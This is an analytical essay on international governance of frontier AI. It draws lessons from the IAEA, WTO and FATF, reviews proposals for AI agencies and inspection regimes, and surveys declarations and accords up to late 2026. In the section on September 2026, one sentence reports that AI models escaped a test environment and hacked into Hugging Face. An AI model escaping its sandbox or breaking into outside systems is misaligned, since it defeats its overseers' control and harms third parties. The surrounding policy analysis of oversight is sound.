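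In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, but two governments chose the response. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran had by then produced about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The attacks left inspectors knowing less than before, because they lost access to the bombed sites. In early 2026 the agency still couldn't verify what had become of the uranium.

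### Trade disputes without an appeal court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) centralised judging more than any of the other five regimes. A member could take another to a panel, and the losing side could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. Their ruling became binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The WTO couldn't force the loser to comply, but it could allow the winner to raise tariffs against the loser up to a set amount. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that this works by reciprocity, because each member can take back its own concessions. When the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union threatened tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month.

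The United States came to believe that the WTO's appeal judges were inventing obligations that members had never accepted. It blocked new appointments, which need consensus, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had the three judges it needed to hear a case. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to this body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. Members brought nearly 600 complaints in the WTO's first 25 years, or about 24 a year, but have usually brought about ten a year or fewer since then.

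World trade in goods grew from about $19 trillion in 2019 to about $24 trillion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. This could mean that WTO members keep most of the rules without a final judge, or that companies had already built their supply chains and governments saw no benefit in disrupting them, whatever the law required. The United States introduced tariffs in 2025 despite its promises to the WTO, which gives some support to the second explanation. Even so, the WTO's director-general estimated that year that 72 per cent of world trade still took place on the organisation's basic terms, down from about 80 per cent.

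Cihon and colleagues describe the WTO as so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. They also warn that centralised institutions can be brittle. The WTO's Appellate Body proved brittle because one member could disable it for everybody, and in early 2026 it still had no judges. More than fifty other members, including China, the European Union's members and, since 2025, the United Kingdom, have built a partial substitute by agreeing to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arbitrators can't hear an appeal involving the United States unless it agrees.

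### Enforcement by banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about forty members. It publishes forty recommendations, for example that banks must know who their customers are. Experts from other governments visit each country and grade its laws and how well they work. Over 200 countries and territories have agreed to take part, directly or through regional bodies.

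A country with serious weaknesses goes on a "grey list" and promises to carry out an action plan. The worst go on a "black list", and the FATF asks all governments to protect their banks from those countries. None of this is legally binding in itself, but banks elsewhere start asking more questions about payments from a listed country, or stop handling them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

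Governments usually respond when the FATF names them. It named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and had removed them all from its list by 2006. Pakistan completed 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022 to get off the grey list. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. It is much less clear that money laundering has fallen. A United Nations study in 2011 estimated that authorities seized only about 0.2 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Governments have a strong incentive to pass the laws that assessors check, but less incentive to prosecute wealthy launderers.

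The lists may also depend on American power. Most international banks need access to dollars, and the United States can cut them off. A list that threatened only a country's reputation would probably have achieved far less. This dependence may also explain some of the lists' limits. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but never put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea were still on the black list in early 2026. Iran and North Korea were already under heavy sanctions and had less access to foreign banks to lose. South Africa and Nigeria, which had much more access to lose, carried out their plans and left the grey list in October 2025.

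### How much six cases can prove

The regimes with the clearest results could deny cheats and outsiders something valuable, such as a market or access to banks. This usually worked only against countries weaker than the ones imposing it. The WTO's judges could rule against the United States only until it blocked other members from replacing them, and Russia has avoided a FATF listing, while smaller countries have not. Countries of equal power need a different threat, which for the United States and the Soviet Union was a renewed arms race. Central enforcement explains little of the success of any of the six regimes, since even the Security Council depends on governments to carry out its sanctions.

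The record is less clear on whether verification helps treaties hold. Inspections may not explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty has held better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A uranium enrichment plant is much harder to hide than a laboratory, so the two treaties might have had different records even with identical inspections.

The broader evidence is discouraging. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of 224 quantitative studies, which found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on other subjects, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Oversight and transparency were not linked to better results. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also seemed to do better, perhaps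 because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can agree.

This fits the FATF and the early WTO well, and Montreal's trade ban is the kind of mechanism Poirier and Hoffman recommend. But their finding about oversight doesn't show that inspections are useless. Governments may insist on inspectors mainly where they expect cheating, which would make those treaties look worse than treaties on easier subjects. In the repeated game, early detection deters nobody unless a response follows, so a review that looks at oversight and enforcement separately could easily miss the value of having both.

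Both kinds of evidence are biased because they cover only agreements that governments were willing to make. A state is more likely to sign a treaty that it already means to keep, so high compliance may be weak evidence that the treaty changed anything. The evidence also leaves out agreements that states never concluded but might have with better verification. The 2001 plan for biological weapons inspections failed partly because one government doubted that it would catch cheats, so it has no compliance record to study.

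## One AI agency or many bodies: the proposals of 2020 to 2025

Governments can regulate AI through one international body or divide the work among several. They faced this choice as early as 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked the panel at the G7 the next year, and the talks moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. A looser Global Partnership on AI followed in 2020. Researchers have since proposed much stronger bodies, but governments have not created any of them.

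### The trade-offs in 2020

During the OECD talks, Cihon and colleagues looked to older regimes for lessons about AI. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a subject, so a regime can be more or less centralised.

They thought a central body would have more political power and cost less to take part in. The WTO could set common principles for nearly all trade, whereas the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion body, has no mandate even to consolidate principles. Environmental law has hundreds of overlapping agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them all. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same scarce technical experts.

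On the other side, central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a cut of 38 per cent among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have most of the technology and companies know more about it than governments do. Central bodies can also be hard to reform, and they give lobbyists a single target. (But a big company can send people to every meeting of a fragmented regime, which its critics often can't afford to do.)

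A central body also has to trade off how many states join against how much it requires of them. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still withdrew. With several smaller agreements, a powerful state could accept some rules without accepting all of them.

The remaining considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, each gave reasons both for and against a central body. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and they got a treaty banning the mines. A single body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. Various trade agreements eventually merged into the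 WTO, for example, although this took decades.

These considerations apply to different tasks. Slowness and the trade-off between breadth and depth mainly affect rule-making. The savings are probably largest in verification, where one team of inspectors could replace dozens. Brittleness is most dangerous in judging, as the collapse of the WTO's Appellate Body showed. A regime could therefore centralise verification while leaving judging to the parties.

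Cihon and colleagues did not recommend either course outright. They warned that locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a weak institution can block better ones and a public failure can discredit later attempts. They suggested watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another or coordinated, and whether they filled the gaps between them.

### An "IAEA for superintelligence"

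In spring 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an international agency for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

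Critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger of AI as they had on that of nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA had itself failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) answers each objection, and its answer about software is the best. A trained model is easy to copy, but training one at the frontier takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. Inspectors could therefore watch the training, though they would have much less to watch once somebody had released or stolen the model.

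Belfield is less convincing on whether governments agree about the danger. In 2024 there seemed to be "a remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security. But governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and still conclude that they need it first. The IAEA's inspections have worked much better than the enforcement that is supposed to follow them.

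The first detailed plans were strict. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the threshold was 10²¹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model). By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about twice that much computation for GPT-2, a 2019 model. An international organisation would have handled monitoring, enforcement and research, and the parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The proposal gave a common body more authority than most later designs did, and no government adopted it.

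### Four institutions, or certificates for countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) divided the work among four possible institutions. A commission would report on what scientists agree about, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but it might become politicised and would have little research to draw on. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Its standards might lag behind the technology, and countries might not join. A third would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, which somebody might misuse. The fourth would gather safety researchers in a joint project, as CERN does for particle physics, but might draw them away from the companies whose models most need the work.

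Only the governance organisation would be a central authority in the sense used here. The others could be useful without having power over anyone, like the fund that pays developing countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol. The commission has come closest to existing, since the United Nations has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a governance organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license AI developers. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted common minimum standards and could enforce them, much as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' rules on money laundering. Participating states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and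 could refuse to sell those countries chips.

Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, sets safety standards and audits countries, but it doesn't ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards and can bar airlines from countries that don't.

The scheme cleverly makes enforcement a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker is usually a burden, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this scheme, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. The scheme also fits the evidence that treaties on trade and finance achieve their aims more often than other treaties.

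However, the threat works only against countries that need the others' markets more than the others need theirs. Most of the world would be very unlikely to give up American AI because the United States had lost its certificate, just as the FATF did not put Russia on either of its lists after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The scheme also excludes AI that governments build directly for military or intelligence purposes, because Trager and colleagues expected military agreements to take longer. A government could therefore avoid the civilian rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

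They hoped that a global summit would agree on milestones, and that governments would settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain held a summit that November. But Leicht recounts in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the British failed to establish a lasting series of summits on safety, and that France later removed safety from the agenda.

### The regime complex

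By March 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded. They believed one body could not manage AI because its problems were too varied, its developers and users too diverse, and relations between the great powers too poor. They expected a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members. Together, these institutions would share scientific knowledge, promote common standards, spread the benefits of AI, and protect collective security. Governments would adapt existing institutions where possible and create new ones when necessary.

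This has proved a good prediction. By early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues could list principles from the OECD, a recommendation from UNESCO, a code of conduct from the G7, a Council of Europe convention, and AI safety institutes in several countries. (These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models.)

It is less clear that the regime complex is a good plan. One test Cihon and colleagues proposed was whether existing bodies would fill the gaps, and on frontier AI they mostly haven't. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) find that most efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to limit the development of the most capable systems. This doesn't show that a single agency would have done better, because the governments that did not want such limits would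 have had to create it.

### Three designs for frontier AI

Later designs address the gap left by the regime complex. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor frontier developers, and help countries share the benefits of AI. It would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and might eventually inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to comply, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. Only a few countries would have to join at first, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

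Belfield expects the agency to leave out China because of rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to existing chip export controls, and American fears of espionage. China's absence makes the agency easier to set up but much less useful. American officials would most want to know what Chinese developers were doing, and an agency of American allies could not inspect them.

Scholefield and colleagues would include both countries and have the safety institutes set a computing threshold and audit every model above it during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, development would have to pause. Under the paper's summary, the institutes could order a pause, but under its detailed recommendations, the states would handle enforcement, including pauses.

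The difficulty is that each institute belongs to a government and, for security reasons, may be able to examine only models from its own country. The other institutes would have to accept its results, so the Americans would have to trust a Chinese institute's approval of a Chinese model, and vice versa. China also had no official institute when the paper appeared, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues say that an international inspection body "may be beneficial" for reducing suspicion between states, but their design seems to need such a body more than that phrase suggests.

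The strictest of the three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and allow clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in monitored facilities.

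An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would control a Coalition Technical Body. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions. Both would also use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

| Design | Rules | Verification | Judging | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Common organisation, with national regulators | Common organisation checks countries, which check companies | Common organisation grants or refuses certificates | States restrict trade |
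| Belfield | Common agency | Common agency monitors developers | Common agency certifies countries' rules | States withhold chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Network of national institutes | National institutes and private auditors, perhaps with common inspectors | National institutes decide whether a risk is acceptable | States pause development |
| Scher and colleagues | Common technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The United States and China separately, with the technical body's help | Technical body can order a pause, with a dispute process for the parties | States impose sanctions or disrupt projects |

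None of these designs gives a common body its own means of enforcement, so the debate over whether to create an agency is narrower than it first appears. The designs differ most on verification, specifically on whether governments would trust a common inspector, one another's institutes, or only their own intelligence services.

A computing limit goes out of date, which strengthens the case for making rules in common. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to build what would take about 8 × 10²⁵ today. If every party had to ratify each change, the limit would always be years behind. The head of the technical body could therefore tighten it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive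 Council approved it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten limits without each ratifying the change, but more slowly and only for chemicals the protocol already covers.

The draft's inspections have a more serious flaw. A party could request an urgent inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Each country would still have its own intelligence, and a veto would look suspicious. But if the two powers are willing to accept inspections at all, it is odd to let either one block an inspection of itself.

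Countries without a seat on the council, such as France, would object to its control over their research. A French laboratory might need permission from the American and Chinese governments to train a medium-sized medical model. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology and other safe uses, but the same two governments could veto those too. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as a reflection of power and say the council could expand. That may explain why the arrangement is realistic, but it gives France little reason to regard the council's authority as legitimate.

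### Do the major powers have a reason to join?

Leicht thinks all such designs put too much effort into institutions and too little into motives. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it needs little from other countries. It would not join a Chinese-led process, and countries that did might lose access to American chips and models. Both countries would also have to let outsiders near some of their most closely guarded secrets. Middle powers have little leverage, and the leading countries may suspect them of using safety rules to catch up.

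Leicht also doubts that most governments understand what is at stake. When the United States proposed to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, few governments contested their placement. Leicht takes this as evidence that their diplomats were not paying attention, but the governments may have bargained in private or expected the policy not to last.

Wilkinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about existing institutions. The UN usually can't overrule powerful states on technology, lacks technical staff, and is cutting its budget. When it negotiates by consensus, it tends to settle for what its least willing members will accept. The European Union can pass strict laws, but few countries have copied its approach to AI. Public bodies are also much poorer than the companies they would regulate. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, while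 one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion.

These are good explanations of why governments have not agreed, but they don't show that the United States has nothing to gain. It can restrain American companies by itself, but not Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American government that feared losing control of AI would therefore have a strong reason to want China to stop too. Leicht's argument depends on leaders continuing to think that winning the race is safe for the winner.

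Leicht's point about timing is harder to answer. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became politically important, national leaders took over from the specialists, reopened their compromises, and nearly stopped the law from passing. A world treaty would take longer and could go through several such reversals. Framework conventions, which Scholefield and colleagues review, reduce this risk by setting broad aims first and leaving the details to later protocols. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a 1985 framework convention. But this helps only if governments still share the broad aims when they negotiate the details.

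### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction unacceptable. Their precedents include the nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the stricter bank rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. Leicht likewise expects narrow agreements, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, that respond to particular events.

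Such examples may exaggerate how useful crises are, because people remember the ones that led to reform. The COVID-19 pandemic produced a disjointed response, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge. A disaster could also convince governments that AI is so powerful they must get ahead of their rivals. Governments sometimes act before a crisis. They banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, though this was probably easier because few armies thought they needed them.

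If AI follows the precedents, a crisis would be more likely to lead to common rules with national enforcement than to a powerful world regulator. The conventions after Chernobyl require states to report accidents and help one another, but they don't let an international body shut down a dangerous reactor. After the financial crisis, governments agreed on common standards for banks and left national regulators to apply them.

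Scher and colleagues reject waiting because the first serious disaster might be one that nobody survives. Whether they are right depends partly on whether smaller failures come first and governments recognise them as warnings. If so, preparation will matter a great deal. Leicht would prepare short, modular agreements that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis, agree on procedures for shutting down models, and set up direct lines between governments. They found that crisis responses worked best when they could use existing institutions and monitoring. Leaders could agree on a training limit quickly, but they would have trouble verifying it if nobody had already been tracking the chips.

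## What governments have agreed to and refused on frontier AI

Since 2023, governments have signed several declarations on frontier models, set up a scientific panel and opened for signature one treaty, mainly about human rights. They have not given any common body the power to inspect a developer or stop a training run, and the United States has repeatedly said it doesn't want such a body.

### Binding and non-binding promises

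Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, an agreement can be a treaty whatever its title. The 1963 memorandum of understanding that set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow appears in the US government's treaty series. Britain normally uses the title "memorandum of understanding" for agreements it does not consider binding.

An agreement is legally binding if the states took on legal obligations in it, and a court judges this mainly from the text. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement, but the International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were one, because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted. Even a spoken promise can bind a state. Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat in 1919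 that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the court's predecessor ruled that this promise was binding.

The difference between a treaty obligation and a political commitment matters most when a state breaks its promise. If a treaty is breached, the other parties may be able to suspend their own obligations or take countermeasures. If the promise was only political, they can only do what they were already free to do, such as cancel a summit or refuse aid. Such responses can still do harm, as they have to countries on the Financial Action Task Force's lists.

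The UN General Assembly can create UN bodies and spend the UN's money by resolution, but its resolutions are usually only recommendations to states. Companies can't make treaties, so their pledges have legal effect only if national law gives them some.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to studying the risks together, but it created no legal duties and left most of the responsibility for testing to developers.

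At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments considered when a model would be too dangerous. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* describes a statement on criteria for such risks, which China did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

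The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature that September. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and they have considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies. Each party supervises AI at home and reports to a conference of the parties. Disputes are settled by negotiation. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It still lacked them a year after opening for signature.

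In February 2025 a summit in Paris produced a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, and the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes China. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government objected that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not properly address national security, so it was not rejecting international rules as such.

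In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal put more weight on sharing AI with poorer countries and coordinating national rules than on checking what developers do.

A month later the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but may not prescribe policy. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but when it appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

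In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered at the UN that October, the United States had already rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance over AI". It was more favorable to arms control, calling compliance with existing agreements essential and predicting that AI would increase confidence in them.

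Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, put the position more bluntly: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, argued that AI governance must be local, and that centralising control in the name of safety makes it easier to use AI for tyranny. He accepted domestic regulation of particular uses and industries. His argument is coherent against a world regulator with coercive powers but weak against the Global Dialogue, which he also criticised, because the Dialogue can't control anyone. He complained that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", so he seems to have disliked its subject as much as its structure.

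### September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to slow down and called for independent evaluators to have complete access to the companies (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, responded on 21 September with a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. It asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution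 that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

The first 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign minister of Türkiye. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that Britain, France, the United States and China had not signed. Nine more countries soon joined, but the United States and China still had not, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

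Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. But the Call doesn't mention enforcement or judging compliance, which the IAEA's board does. It also leaves the capability levels undefined. The German group AlgorithmWatch thought the approach too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a world agreement would take years, whereas governments could already enforce European law and laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His point about hacking is fair, but existing laws are less helpful against a developer in a country that doesn't want to prosecute.

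The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said his Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also rejected regulating AI in advance, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for "a single set of global principles and standards".

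On 23 September France organised a Security Council briefing on AI. The Council could in principle impose AI rules on every UN member, as it did for biological and nuclear materials in 2004, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

The two countries were more willing to deal with each other. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI earlier that month during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

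Such a channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, because the first government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But neither statement defines an incident or names the officials at each end. By contrast, the 1963 hotline memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at both terminals.

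On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord provides for four layers of control in each company: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

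Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is roughly how Austin saw all international law. The accord contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), objected that companies could "define what counts as safety". Her criticism seems right, because an auditor can do little if the company can choose both who does the audit and what it tests.

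### Shenzhen, Paris and Manchester

The White House had promised another exchange with China by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean Trump and Xi's next meeting, which took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed AI there, so on that reading the exchange happened, but accounts of the summit mention no separate session of the new dialogue.

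The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after their talks that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called this a major achievement of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The leaders could have included it in the joint declaration on strategic stability, oil supplies and UN reform that they issued with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not defined them, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

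In theory the military understanding could bind both countries, as Norway's spoken promise about Greenland bound Norway. But Norway had given a definite answer to a definite request, whereas nobody has said what counts as a major military action. An earlier understanding between Xi and President Biden, from November 2024, covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House did put it in writing.

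France had meanwhile won support from governments and companies for a more detailed text. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, begins with a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the other commitments. Signatories will publish non-sensitive evaluation results, warn one another of serious incidents, and study a special mechanism for cooperation. Developers will disclose known risks and build ways to shut their models down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

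Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries that did (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister took part and stressed that states could supervise models in different ways, and that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA concluded that the Paris Call lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

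Britain wants to go further during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 normally works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Argentina, so Britain will probably have to choose between a weak text that every member accepts and a stronger one that only some accept.

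| Instrument | Legal form | Rules | Verification | Judging and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political declaration | Each state | Developers, with some government testing | None |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Company pledge | Each company | Each company, perhaps with outside evaluators | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | The parties | National supervisors, with reports to the parties | National remedies and negotiation |
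| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | UN resolution | None | None; the panel reviews research | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 | Chinese proposal | Coordination of national rules | None proposed | None proposed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Political declaration | States, perhaps later a UN institution | Outside evaluators, perhaps later the institution | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | None | Each government gives its own account of incidents | None |
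| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company pledge | The companies | Internal teams and outside auditors | Each company's board |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Pledge by states and companies | Signatories, through a common framework | Outside experts | None yet; governments are to clarify liability |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | British proposal | G20 members and other states | Independent checks | None announced |

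### Who refuses what

The United States objects to a common authority for any of the four tasks. It is less consistent about binding rules. At Shenzhen Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. His administration tightened its binding controls on chip exports the same week. The White House Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The United States therefore seems willing to make rules alone and to discuss some with China, but not to let an international body make or apply them. A treaty between the two countries remains possible in principle, though The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks one is "very, very unlikely"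 for the foreseeable future.

American policy can also change quickly. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the administration had stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, then lifted the block in October. The American government evidently does not always object to foreign testers, and national bodies like the British institute could do much of the checking in a decentralised agreement.

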